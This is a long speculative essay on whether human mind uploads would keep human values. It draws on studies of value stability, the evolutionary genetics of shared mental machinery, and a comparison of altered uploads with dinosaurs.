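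Research on new parents gives the argument about animals some indirect support. *How Entry into Parenthood Shapes Gender Role Attitudes* (Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues, 2017) used British data that followed the same people over several years. Women's views on gender roles changed after the birth of a child, though only after some time. The effect was large for women and men who had held progressive views, and larger still for those more likely to have settled into a traditional division of work. The researchers conclude that the parents were mainly reducing cognitive dissonance by bringing their opinions into line with their lives. Uploads that lived without harming animals might adjust their opinions in the same way. But views about who should look after a baby are attitudes, which psychologists expect to change more easily than values.

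### Drift in simulated characters

Researchers have recently begun to measure whether characters played by language models keep their values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, had three models play about 1,200 characters, with backgrounds and values taken from real respondents to the World Values Survey, and made them debate one another in nearly 4,000 conversations. On the stricter of two scoring schemes, more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, and only 2% to 6% drifted after that. Neither result is much of a guide to uploads. The characters got their values from a written description, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that such instructions lose influence as a conversation grows longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses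 another cause of drift: models tend to return to whichever character their training reinforced most. An upload's values would be part of its emulated brain, so they would not depend on instructions or compete with a separate trained character. The low rate of drift is also weak evidence that uploads would keep their values, because each character had only about six conversations, and Atif and colleagues do not claim that their simulations reproduce how human values evolve over time.

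### Would an ageless mind settle down?

Human values become more settled with age. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, seven times between 2008 and 2020. Most of the change occurred among Millennials, the youngest generation in the sample, while the average values of the oldest generation hardly changed.

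*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German surveys that had followed people for 18 and 26 years. It found that people's values kept changing until about age 40. As people got older, they cared more about the welfare of others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power.

Hanson makes a similar prediction for ems. Most of them would be at least fifty subjective years old, because workers are most productive at around that age. He expects them to prefer peace to excitement, as older people do today. He also thinks minds lose flexibility as they adapt to a particular environment, so within a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

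This assumes that people settle down because of experience. They may also settle down because their brains age, and human studies can't easily separate the two, since everyone who gains forty years of experience also gets forty years older. If experience is responsible, a 300-year-old upload's values would hardly drift. But if brain ageing is responsible, an upload that kept the brain of a thirty-year-old would stay as changeable as a thirty-year-old for as long as it ran. It would also avoid any changes in values caused by physical decline, such as losing interest in pleasure as the senses dull.

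The more important a value is to someone, the less it seems to change. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found this tendency among 2,875 Australian adults they followed for two years. An upload devoted to its family and mildly fond of adventure would probably lose its fondness for adventure first. But a fast upload might live through much more time than the study covered.

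### A thousand years in one year

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 years in each calendar year. It would live through the twelve years of the Dutch study in a little over four days, and through a century in about five weeks.

A simple calculation shows what that much experience could do. Take a large group of uploads and rank them by how much they care about tradition, then rank them again after each has lived another ten years. Suppose the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the old scores predicted the new ones perfectly, and 0 that they were no help at all.) Suppose also that changes compound independently, so that what happens in one decade has no bearing on the next. The correlations then multiply, and after *n* decades the correlation with the starting values is

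*r = 0.8ⁿ*

After a century, *r* is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. How much an upload cared about tradition at the start would barely predict how much it cared by then.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, but 0.8 is a plausible figure. In the Dutch study, the average correlation between one survey and the next, about two years later, was 0.53. If those changes had compounded, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.02 after six intervals, but over the full twelve years it was 0.44.

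Much of the early drop probably comes from the questionnaires. People answer slightly differently from day to day even when their values haven't changed, which lowers the correlation between any two surveys by roughly the same factor, however far apart they are. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes most of that effect and gives 0.83 as a rough estimate of how stable people's values were over the extra ten years.

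Stability might also level off, because some of the differences between people may be permanent. A timid boy may still be a cautious man at ninety. Suppose that half of the variation between uploads comes from lasting differences of temperament, and that only the other half drifts. If *s* is the correlation of the drifting half from one decade to the next, the overall correlation after *n* decades is

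*r = 0.5 + 0.5sⁿ*

To match the earlier figure of 0.8 after one decade, *s* must be 0.6. The results then look very different in the long run:

| Experience | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | Correlation if all changes compound | Correlation if half the variation is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.7 days | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 years | 18 days | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 100 years | 37 days | 0.11 | 0.50 |
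| 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Existing data can't easily show which formula is closer to the truth. After 26 years, the length of the longer German survey, the first formula gives 0.56 and the second gives 0.63. Studies of personality have the same difficulty. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports average correlations of 0.68 between the first and third years and 0.69 between the third and sixth. Their product is 0.47, but the actual correlation between the first and sixth years was 0.56. Either permanent differences or ordinary noise in the answers would explain the gap.

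The migrants whose values returned to their earlier levels are some evidence that people have a baseline. Whether an upload would keep that baseline depends on what causes it. A temperament built into the brain would survive faithful copying. But people may also stay the same because they have the same friends, live in a society that changes slowly, and wake up every day in a body with the same needs. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would lose much of this. A one-minute phone call from its biological sister would last nearly seventeen hours for the upload.

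Correlations also don't measure changes that all uploads share. If every upload came to care less about tradition by the same amount, they would keep their places in the ranking and the correlation would stay at 1. Hanson and Oesterheld mostly predict shared changes, since nearly all ems would face the same low wages and lack of children.

An upload can run fast without living long, and a spur that exists for only an hour has little time to change. Slate Star Codex describes how an employer could give a surgeon one good night's sleep, save a copy, and start again from that copy whenever the working surgeon got tired. Even after a thousand years of operations, each new surgeon would start with the same values as the first. The uploads most likely to drift would be those that kept running and kept their memories, such as the programmers Hanson imagines spending a subjective lifetime on a single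 piece of software.

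## Does sexual reproduction keep human minds alike, and what follows if uploads lack it?

Uploads would change individually through experience, and they would also reproduce differently from humans. A human child inherits a new mixture of two parents' genes, whereas a new upload would usually be a copy of an existing one. Some evolutionary psychologists think that mixing genes has kept all human minds to the same basic design. If they are right, uploads could eventually depart from that design in ways that humans never could.

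### How recombination works

A person carries two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and the two may differ slightly. When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, matching chromosomes swap segments. The egg or sperm then gets only one copy of each gene, and chance determines which. Biologists call this shuffling recombination.

A woman with one copy of a rare gene version will pass it to about half of her children. If she has two rare versions on different chromosomes, only about a quarter of her children will get both. Neighbouring genes on the same chromosome are usually inherited together, but over enough generations, swaps of DNA between paired chromosomes separate most of them too.

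Recombination can both make siblings differ from one another and keep human minds alike, because some traits need only one gene, while others need hundreds working together.

### Why complex machinery should be nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), two founders of evolutionary psychology, compared living things to car engines in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. The radiator hose can be any colour, and a slightly worse part makes the engine run slightly worse. But a radically different part stops the engine unless the parts around it change to match. Complex adaptations, such as eyes and emotions, similarly work only when many genes act together. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that nearly everyone in a sexually reproducing species must have the same complex adaptations.

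Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gave an example in 2008. Suppose a new mental ability needs six genes, and 10% of people have each gene, independently of the others. The chance that somebody has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Someone with one of the genes has a one in 100,000 chance of having the other five, so a gene that is useless without the others almost never helps its carrier. If the complete ability let people raise 10% more children, each gene would give its carriers an average advantage of one in a million, and luck has far more influence than that on which genes spread.

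The odds become good only when all the genes are already common:

| Share of people with each gene | Chance of having all six | Chance that a person with one has the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 15,625 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32 |
| 90% | 53% | 59% |
| 99% | 94% | 95% |

Complex adaptations must therefore have evolved one gene at a time. The first gene spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has it, another gene that improves on it can spread, and then another that relies on both. By the time the adaptation has dozens of parts, everyone has nearly all of them. Yudkowsky calls the result, that all normal humans share the same complex mental machinery, the psychological unity of humankind. Anthropology gives this some independent support. Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known culture includes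 storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy, though cultures facing similar problems could have developed some of the same habits separately.

Recombination would also break up existing rival designs. Suppose two equally large populations had different designs for a mental mechanism, each built by its own versions of 20 genes, and then interbred. Once the genes had mixed thoroughly, only about two in a million egg or sperm cells would carry a complete set of 20 from either population, so most children would inherit a mixture of the two sets.

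Men and women have different organs but nearly all the same genes. A man carries genes for building a womb and passes them to his daughters. The sexes develop differently because a switch on the Y chromosome turns on one programme of development or the other. Biologists now know that this switch is a gene called SRY; Tooby and Cosmides identified the wrong gene. *Sexes Are Polymorphisms* says SRY evolved some 160 to 200 million years ago.

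People's genes still vary a great deal, and Tooby and Cosmides think parasites are the main reason. A germ species can go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, adapting to that host's proteins. If children were exact copies of their parents, the parents' germs would already be adapted to them. Recombination gives each child a new mix of proteins without changing the overall design. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The houses are much the same to live in, but termites can eat only the wooden one.

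### Ruffs, lizards and other exceptions

Some animals have more than one design within a sex. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male, called Independents, Satellites and Faeders, which differ in size, plumage, hormones and mating behaviour. McGrath (2023), in *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies*, explains that a single block of genes, called a supergene, controls these differences. The genes in a supergene often sit in reverse order along the chromosome. A reversed stretch can't easily swap segments with a normal one, so its genes pass to the next generation together. *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* dates the Faeder version to 3.8 million years ago and the Satellite version to about half a million years ago. *Ancient but dynamic* lists other supergenes that control wing patterns in butterflies, mating types in sparrows and the number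 of queens in ant colonies.

Complex differences can therefore persist within a sexual species, so "necessarily universal" is too strong. But these exceptions support the reasoning behind the rule, because the rival designs have survived where recombination has largely stopped.

Tooby and Cosmides wrote that nobody had observed even 20 cooperating genes linked together in this way in humans. The evidence is incomplete, because personality studies have almost entirely left out large rearrangements of DNA, including reversed stretches (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025, *Personality Genomics*). Still, people would probably have noticed a human type as distinctive as the Faeder by now.

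In other species, variation in a single gene can select between designs. *Evolutionary Genetics* (Arslan and Penke, 2014) describes side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three throat colours. Orange males hold large territories with several mates, blue males guard one mate closely, and yellow males sneak into territories by passing as females. Orange males steal mates from blue ones, yellow males steal them from orange ones, and blue males are good at keeping yellow ones away. Whichever colour is rarest tends to do well, so none disappears, a pattern biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

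Some researchers have suggested that psychopathy persists in humans for a similar reason. Exploiting others may be a successful strategy as long as most people are trusting. If so, a minority of people might care little about others because they are adapted to a different way of life.

Tooby and Cosmides set a high standard for such claims. Researchers would have to show that the traits fit together as a strategy, that the strategy brings more reproductive success when it is rare, and that the predicted mix of types matches the actual one. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had met this standard. More recently, Brendan Zietsch reviewed the genetic evidence and found strong reasons to think that balancing selection, the broader process that preserves rival genetic variants, has not substantially shaped complex human traits. *Are Heritable Individual Differences Just Genetic Noise?*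 disputes how much the tests can prove and argues that inherited differences in personality may still be useful. This dispute has little bearing on whether people share the same mental machinery, because a useful difference in boldness could be a difference in how strongly the same mechanism works.

Critics have also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a gene must become nearly universal before selection can strongly favour another gene that depends on it. Suppose a gene lets people raise 5% more children if they have a partner gene, and does no harm otherwise. If 20% of people have the partner, the average advantage is 1%, which is enough for selection to favour the gene in a large population. If the gene needs five partners, each carried by 20% of people, the average advantage falls to about 0.0016%, and chance would probably outweigh it. The critics are right about pairs of genes, but machinery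 with dozens of interdependent parts would still need most of those parts to be common.

A few people may also lack an ability that almost everyone else has, because one faulty gene may disable a mechanism that takes a hundred genes to build.

### The same machinery with different settings

The more serious objection for values is that people can share a mechanism but differ enormously in how strongly it works. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but one person might lie awake over an injured dog while another forgets it within a minute.

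Genes account for part of such differences. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children’s affective knowledge* cites a meta-analysis that put the heritability of empathy at 35%. Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. The figure doesn't mean that 35% of any one person's empathy is genetic. People have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is about zero because hardly anyone is born with a different number.

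Tooby and Cosmides expected differences of this kind. In their example, everyone has the same mechanism for aggression, but some people have a "shorter fuse". They regard most inherited personality differences as by-products of evolution rather than adaptations. These by-products can still matter a great deal to the people who live with them.

Later DNA studies fit this picture fairly well. Schwaba and colleagues report that inherited differences in personality come from thousands of gene variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers have found well over 1,000 places in the genome associated with the five traits most often used to describe personality. Twin studies usually put the heritability of personality at 30% to 60%, but the common variants that researchers can measure account for only about 10% of the differences. Rare variants, interactions between genes, and unreliable questionnaires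 may explain much of the gap. Predictions for individuals are even weaker, with genetic scores explaining only 1% to 3% of the differences in each trait in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*.

Thousands of small genetic effects fit the view that genes mostly adjust shared machinery much better than the view that there are a few kinds of people, each with its own complex design.

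Social attitudes, which are closer to values, are heritable too. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) summarises earlier twin studies in which genetic differences accounted for 30% to 50% of the variation in right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for collective security and established conventions) and about 30% of the variation in social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups). *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports that earlier research also found altruism and trust to be substantially heritable.

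These percentages are rough. Twins influence each other, which can make genes look more important than they are. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the part of people's pay that depends on which firm employs them. Its apparent heritability fell substantially when they left out twins who worked at the same firm. Twins who discuss politics could similarly inflate heritability estimates for attitudes. But people also tend to choose partners with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and can lead simple twin studies to underestimate the role of genes.

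There is also some direct evidence that inherited settings affect values. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) compared people's genetic scores for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, with their values, using Schwartz's ten types. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The association with neuroticism scores rose and fell smoothly around the circle. A tendency to worry may therefore shift a person's whole order of priorities, though genetic scores like these predict only a little about any one person.

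Populations that reproduce sexually still change genetically. Akbari (2026) applied a new method to DNA from 15,836 West Eurasians and found strong selection on many hundreds of gene variants over the past ten thousand years. Some genetic scores, which combine variants to predict traits today, shifted by one standard deviation, including those for body fat and schizophrenia. After a shift that large, a score that was once average would rank near the 16th or 84th percentile. The traits themselves may have changed by a different amount, because they also depend on how people live.

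The argument still supports a narrower claim about mental mechanisms. As the philosopher David Buller summarises the evolutionary psychologists' position, inherited differences are unlikely to consist in some people having a complex mechanism that others lack. That seems broadly right, but it doesn't guarantee shared values, which may depend on how the shared mechanisms are set. Two judges may both feel pity and anger, yet one wants criminals to recover, as an end in itself, and the other wants them to suffer, also as an end in itself. And a man whose capacity for pity is close to zero will treat his victims much as he would if he lacked the mechanism.

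### What copying would change

None of this affects a newly made upload. The brain it was copied from grew from recombined genes, and a faithful copy has the same machinery and settings, no matter how uploads reproduce afterwards. A population of exact copies would at first be more uniform than any human family, because its members would not have different settings from genetic shuffling. Computers can check copied files bit by bit, so accidental mutations would be very rare. Losing recombination would remove a limit on how far uploads could diverge, but something else would have to make them diverge.

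The limit disappears for uploads because a copy inherits everything at once. If engineers give an upload six changes that work only in combination, all its copies have all six, and so do copies of those copies. Now suppose a biological parent has one copy of each of six unlinked genes and a partner has none of them. The chance that a child inherits all six is (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. If the child's partner also has none of them, a given grandchild's chance is one in 4,096. With 20 genes, even the first child would inherit them all only about once in a million times.

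Selection could therefore act on the whole combination from the start. In Yudkowsky's example, each gene gave its carriers almost no average advantage because it so rarely occurred with all the others. If 10% of uploads had all six changes, each of those uploads would get the full benefit. Even a combination that began in a single upload could spread without any of its parts first becoming common.

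Over time, separate lineages could build up different machinery. One might gain a new sense for patterns in data, then a pleasure that depends on that sense, then a kind of memory that depends on the pleasure. Another might lose the need for sleep and reorganise its memory around that. After fifty such steps, neither lineage could simply adopt the other's newest parts, because it would lack the older parts they depend on. Animal species diverge in a similar way once they stop interbreeding.

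Human groups have stayed much more alike genetically. Tooby and Cosmides report that 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7% between "races". People travel and have children with outsiders, so gene variants that arise in one place can end up almost anywhere. Uploads could live on the same computer and talk every day without any such exchange.

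Uploads would still need a source of new machinery, though. Tooby and Cosmides point out that engineers who redesign a car change many parts at once so that the parts still fit together, which random mutation almost never does. People who could edit uploads might be able to do the same. But while uploads remained as hard to redesign as Hanson assumes, their machinery would probably stay close to the human pattern, even after a million rounds of copying. Experience might change the machinery's settings but would be unlikely to create a new emotion.

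The genetics is well established, but applying it to uploads is an analogy. The analogy depends on engineers being able to add a working set of changes to a mind. The parts of a brain may be so interdependent that, for a long time, engineers could only strengthen or weaken what is already there.

### Could anything take recombination's place?

If Tooby and Cosmides are right about parasites, uploads would need another defence against a similar threat. Malicious software that broke into one upload could break into all its copies. Engineers could protect the copies by running each on differently arranged code that computes the same mind, so defence against attack need not make uploads' values differ.

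Recombination's role in keeping machinery common would be harder to replace, though shared software could do some of it. If most uploads ran on the same system, anyone selling a new mental skill would design it around features most of them had, so that it worked in as many minds as possible. Lineages without those features would miss out, so they would have a reason to stay compatible. Similarly, a gene does best when the genes it depends on are already common, and it can travel with them as a package only in special cases, such as the ruff's supergene. But a software company can put everything a product needs into one package. If sellers of mental skills did the same, lineages would have less reason to stay compatible.

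Merging two uploads into one would be closer to sex, if it proved possible. If chance determined which parts came from which upload, merging would break up sets of changes that work together, and many of the resulting minds would work badly. Few uploads would accept that risk if they could choose the parts and keep those sets intact. Merging would also become harder as lineages grew apart. Recently separated copies might combine easily, but minds with different machinery might have no workable mixture, so merging would have to start early and happen often to keep a population alike.

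Uploads could also trade modules, which are self-contained parts of a mind such as a skill or a sense. Bacteria do something similar when they pass genes to unrelated bacteria. Trade would spread useful changes between lineages and make them more alike in some respects, but each module would arrive intact, so trade would not break up new machinery as recombination does. It would mainly standardize the connections between parts, because a module has to behave predictably for the rest of the mind to use it. Two uploads could exchange many skills and still have different machinery for caring about how those skills were used.

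## Would uploads differ from humans more than humans differ from dinosaurs?

Uploads might take a long time to build new mental machinery, but living as software could make them alien much sooner. One informal argument is that an upload would differ from a human more than a human does from a dinosaur.

The argument that uploads would differ from humans more than humans differ from dinosaurs is about how they live. An upload could still remember its schooldays, which no dinosaur could. But *Maiasaura*, a duck-billed dinosaur, grew from a fertilised egg, got hungry, slept, mated, aged and died, as humans do. Both inherited these traits from a common ancestor, a small lizard-like animal that lived some 320 million years ago. An upload would start life as an adult, run on electricity, multiply by copying and have no fixed lifespan. If somebody also removed its hunger, need for sleep and sexual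 desire, it would lack traits its ancestors had long before there were dinosaurs.

These facts could greatly affect values. Hunger underlies hospitality and much of charity, and sex underlies romance, jealousy and much of vanity. Because everybody dies, people admire those who risk their lives and worry about what they will leave behind. Dinosaurs shared the human desires to eat, mate and stay alive, but a mind that needed no food, wanted no partner and expected to live for ever might eventually find most human novels baffling.

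### What an employer would change in an upload

In 2014, a participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* argued that companies would not employ faithful uploads for long, because altered ones would do the work better. The participant listed dozens of possible changes.

Many of them amount to better tools. An uploaded accountant wouldn't need a simulated keyboard to enter figures into a spreadsheet. It could replay every conversation it had ever had, and an uploaded laboratory worker could know what was in every flask in the building. Two uploads working on the same problem could exchange thoughts directly, without simulated speech.

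An employer could also change an upload's chemistry. The upload's nutrition, oxygen and hormones would be simulated, so the employer could set them to whatever levels produced the best work. The employer could also give the upload a performance-enhancing drug for one task, then remove every trace of it.

The sceptic would also change what the upload wants. Its attention would never wander, it would not feel disrespected by a mildly insulting customer, and it would keep working without pay or job satisfaction. The sceptic expected such changes to make these workers "diverge from being human" very quickly.

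Another participant agreed that employers would make changes like these, but thought better memories and new ways of communicating would not make people very inhuman, since these changes seemed little more extreme than "the addition of the pencil, the telephone and coffee".

That seems right about tools. Someone who can't remember a twelve-digit number can write it down, and nobody thinks this changes what they care about. Coffee is a less reassuring example because it acts on the brain itself. It usually doesn't change a person's aims, but some Parkinson's patients became gamblers because of the drugs they took.

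The sceptic replied with a second list of changes that went well beyond tools. The altered upload would not die. Its emotions would be engineered and its system of rewards would be different, and it would feel pleasure or pain largely on command. It would have no hunger, thirst, sexuality, hormones, sleep or heartbeat. It might run at ten or a hundred times human speed and exist in a hundred versions, each trained in a different language or job. Ordinary tools such as pencils and telephones don't remove hunger, so comparing the upload's changes to them doesn't address this list.

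The other participant questioned whether engineers could make these changes, since being able to run an emulation does not mean being able to redesign it, and asked how anyone would make a worker that never lost focus. The sceptic expected researchers to understand attention well before they could upload anybody, and to have maps of the brains of good and bad workers. The sceptic added that changing attention, reward or pain might take much less skill than redesigning a whole brain.

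Crude changes look feasible, since drugs can already dull pain or sharpen attention, but precise ones would be harder. The sceptic suggested that a worker without a body could do without the vagus nerve and "much of the brain stem". But the brainstem contains cells that supply the rest of the brain with dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline. It also keeps the brain awake, so removing the wrong part would put the worker in a coma.

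### Measuring the distance

We can compare dinosaurs and uploads with humans in at least three ways: by life history (how a creature begins, feeds, reproduces and ends), by brain organisation, and by values, as far as choices reveal them.

The table lists five features of each kind that ordinary humans have and shows which other minds share them. The unedited upload is a faithful copy with a simulated body. The altered upload has undergone every change on the sceptic's second list. No dinosaur brains survive, so the entries for *Maiasaura* rely on casts of dinosaur skulls and on its living relatives, birds and crocodiles.

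| Human feature | *Maiasaura* | Unedited upload | Altered upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from a fertilised egg | Yes | No | No |
| Needs food to live | Yes | No | No |
| Reproduces by mating | Yes | No | No |
| Needs sleep | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ages and dies | Yes | No | No |
| **Life history: features shared** | **5** | **1** | **0** |
| A hypothalamus that drives hunger, thirst and sex | Yes | Yes | No |
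| Dopamine cells that make natural rewards worth pursuing | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cortex built in six layers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regions specialised for language | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connections that store a human life's memories | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Brain organisation: features shared** | **2** | **5** | **3** |
| Goes to trouble for a meal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goes to trouble for a mate | Yes | Yes | No |
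| Protects its young | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Keeps a promise that has become costly | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Gives something up for a stranger | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| **Values shown in choices: features shared** | **3** | **5** | **0 to 3** |

The informal argument is clearly right about life history. A dinosaur lived much more like a human than any upload would, even an unaltered one.

An unedited upload is far closer to humans in brain organisation and values than a dinosaur is, because it is a copy of a human brain. It would still go to some trouble for a simulated meal, although it could survive without one. It would keep its promises about as reliably as the person it was copied from.

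The exact numbers mean little, since a different list would produce different totals. Adding lungs, blood and bones would help the dinosaur, and adding gratitude, embarrassment and jokes would help the upload. Some of the results hold whatever weight each feature gets, though. Suppose the five brain features have positive weights *w₁* to *w₅*, in the order of the table. The scores are then:

- *Maiasaura*: *w₁ + w₂*
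- Unedited upload: *w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅*
- Altered upload: *w₃ + w₄ + w₅*

The unedited upload is closer to humans than the dinosaur is in both brain organisation and values, whatever the weights, because it shares with humans everything the dinosaur does and more. The altered upload is closer in brain organisation only if the cortex, language and memories together count for more than the basic drives. Someone who thinks that hunger and desire are the core of a mind could reasonably put the dinosaur closer. On values, the dinosaur might be closer under any weights if the altered upload's engineered emotions had destroyed its concern for its children and for other people.

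So a faithful upload's values would not differ from a human's more than a human's differ from a dinosaur's, but a heavily altered upload's values could. That would depend on the alterations, since losing hunger and the need for sleep would matter much less to other people than losing concern for them.

Hanson, who assumes that uploads are hard to redesign, expects a smaller difference. *Superintelligence 18*, a later discussion from the same reading group, quotes his suggestion that our descendants' lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers', or farmers' from foragers'. Foragers and farmers who lived side by side often despised each other's customs. But an office worker, a medieval farmer and a forager would all match on every row of the table, so even a difference that provoked a lot of contempt would be tiny compared with the difference between humans and dinosaurs.

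Birds descend from dinosaurs, so anyone who has kept chickens has some idea of how much humans differ from dinosaurs. A broody hen will sit on her eggs for weeks and attack a dog that comes near her chicks. People can easily understand this part of her life, even though she has no concept of a promise.

The table leaves out differences in how minds understand the world. People use metaphors that come from having a body, such as thinking of goals as destinations and actions as steps along a path. Another participant in the reading group worried that an upload that moved in an entirely different way might find these metaphors harder to use. Someone replied that walking along a virtual path should teach the metaphor just as well, but wondered whether digital minds would develop their own metaphors that humans couldn't fully grasp.

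A new upload would remember decades of walking, so it would understand talk of paths and steps. The worry makes more sense for digital minds that have never had a human body, or for uploads that gave theirs up long ago. Even then, the difference might lie only in how these minds describe their goals. For example, a sailor might compare marriage to a harbour and a farmer might compare it to soil, but both can want the same things from it.

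### Does shared ancestry measure likeness?

The argument about dinosaurs is persuasive partly because humans and dinosaurs share a common ancestor, while a computer program seems to be outside that family of living things.

Yudkowsky once made a similar argument about artificial intelligence. ATP synthase, a molecular machine that makes fuel for cells, is nearly the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has hardly changed in two billion years. Evolution tends to preserve such parts because so many other parts depend on them. Two artificial minds need not share any such part, so Yudkowsky concluded that they might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

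Shared molecules are a poor measure of how alike two minds are. A woman and a petunia both have ATP synthase, an enzyme that an upload lacks. By that measure, she would be more like the petunia than like an upload that had all her memories and loved her children.

Phil Goetz, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that ATP synthase is a building block, and life can make very different things out of the same blocks. Nearly every English document contains the word "the", but this does not make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than an English novel is like a Russian one. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by saying his point was about evolution, which locks old parts in place, whereas engineers don't have to keep them. That is a good reason to expect artificial minds to be more varied than living things, but it doesn't make sharing an old part a good measure of how alike two minds are.

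Goetz's example also fits uploads rather well. A Russian translation of *Hamlet* shares hardly a word with the original, while an English restaurant menu shares dozens. To an audience, the translation is still the same play because the characters want the same things and treat each other the same way. Similarly, a faithful upload would be made of different parts from its original, but those parts would be arranged to perform the same functions.

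Even if ancestry were the right measure, an upload would be closer to humans than humans are to dinosaurs. Its most recent common ancestor with its original is the original on the day of the scan. Its brain's design went through all the evolution that separates humans from dinosaurs, including the origin of mammals, primates and speech. An objection that descent through a scanner doesn't count would be about how the upload was born, which is a fact about its life history.

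Ancestry is usually a good guide to how similar animals are, because inherited changes build up slowly, but there are exceptions. Human and octopus eyes work in much the same way, with a lens that projects an image onto a retina, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had very simple eyes at best. Ancestry would be a far worse guide to altered uploads. An engineer could change an upload more in an afternoon than evolution changes a species in a million years, so we couldn't judge how human it still was from how recently it had a human ancestor.

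Yudkowsky also drew a map of possible minds, which avoids the question of ancestry. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because a sexually reproducing species must share most of its complex machinery. Around the dot is a region of "transhuman" minds, which might be much cleverer than humans but would still be people in some sense. A larger region contains the "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into. All other possible minds lie outside these regions.

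A faithful upload belongs in the dot with its original. The sceptic's altered worker would be outside it, perhaps among the transhumans, and a dinosaur would be outside it in a different direction. The map has no scale, so it can't show which of the two is further from the dot.

The map does show that both could be far from humans in everyday terms and still close compared with minds in general. Yudkowsky considers only minds whose descriptions fit in a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. There are up to 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions. The great majority of the minds they describe presumably never had an ancestor that felt hungry or looked after its young, so even a very strange descendant of an upload might look quite human by comparison.

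Yudkowsky mainly wanted to warn against generalising about all possible minds, because each one could be a counterexample. Claims about "uploads" have the same problem once people can alter them freely. Some altered uploads might be more alien than a dinosaur, and others might differ from their originals only in never needing sleep.

### Desires that outlast reproduction

The table lists an unedited upload's values as intact even though most of its life history is gone, which might seem too generous. Humans evolved their desires because those desires helped their ancestors have children. An upload no longer has children in that way, so its desires might be expected to disappear too.

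This confuses why a desire evolved with how it works in a living brain. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* used a phrase common among readers of Yudkowsky: humans are "adaptation executers, not fitness maximizers". People evolved hunger, lust, tenderness towards babies and a wish for respect, rather than an overall goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. In ancestral conditions, people who acted on these desires tended to leave descendants. The same participant mentioned contraceptives. Couples who use them want sex but try to prevent pregnancy, even though the desire for sex evolved because it led to offspring.

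An upload would be in a similar position. Another participant observed that an upload "will possess all of the evolved traits of human brains" unless somebody alters it. These desires can arise whether or not the upload can still have children.

People who don't reproduce provide some evidence that human love and desire don't depend on actually having children. Childless people are often devoted to nieces, pupils or pets, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. Monks and nuns take vows of celibacy because they expect to go on feeling desire. These examples are weaker evidence about old age or hormones, because most of these people could still have had children.

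Menopause is a better test of what happens when reproduction becomes impossible. A woman who reaches it at fifty may live another thirty or forty years, and she doesn't stop loving her husband, friends or grown children, though some women lose interest in sex. Some biologists think natural selection favoured older women who helped raise their grandchildren. If so, a grandmother's affection for her family may still serve the function it evolved for, which makes it weaker evidence that desires can outlast their function. Her love of music or loyalty to an old friend would be harder to explain that way.

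Castration removes a man's fertility and most of his testosterone. Hanson, who considers the possibility of eunuch-like ems, notes that eunuchs have often wanted to marry and had active sex lives. According to the Society for Classical Studies, Roman writers did not treat eunuchs as asexual. The priests of Cybele in *The Golden Ass* have plenty of sex, and the orator Favorinus boasted about his exploits as a eunuch. These stories are rather weak evidence, because *The Golden Ass* is a novel, Favorinus may have exaggerated, and ancient writers say he was born a eunuch rather than castrated.

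The evidence from modern medicine is more mixed. Doctors treat some prostate cancers by cutting off testosterone, and many patients lose much of their sexual desire. A vasectomy also makes a man infertile but leaves his hormones alone, and his desire usually stays much as it was. Losing the ability to reproduce therefore does little to desire by itself, while a change in the chemistry that reaches the brain can affect it a lot. Uploading could also cause one of these changes without the other.

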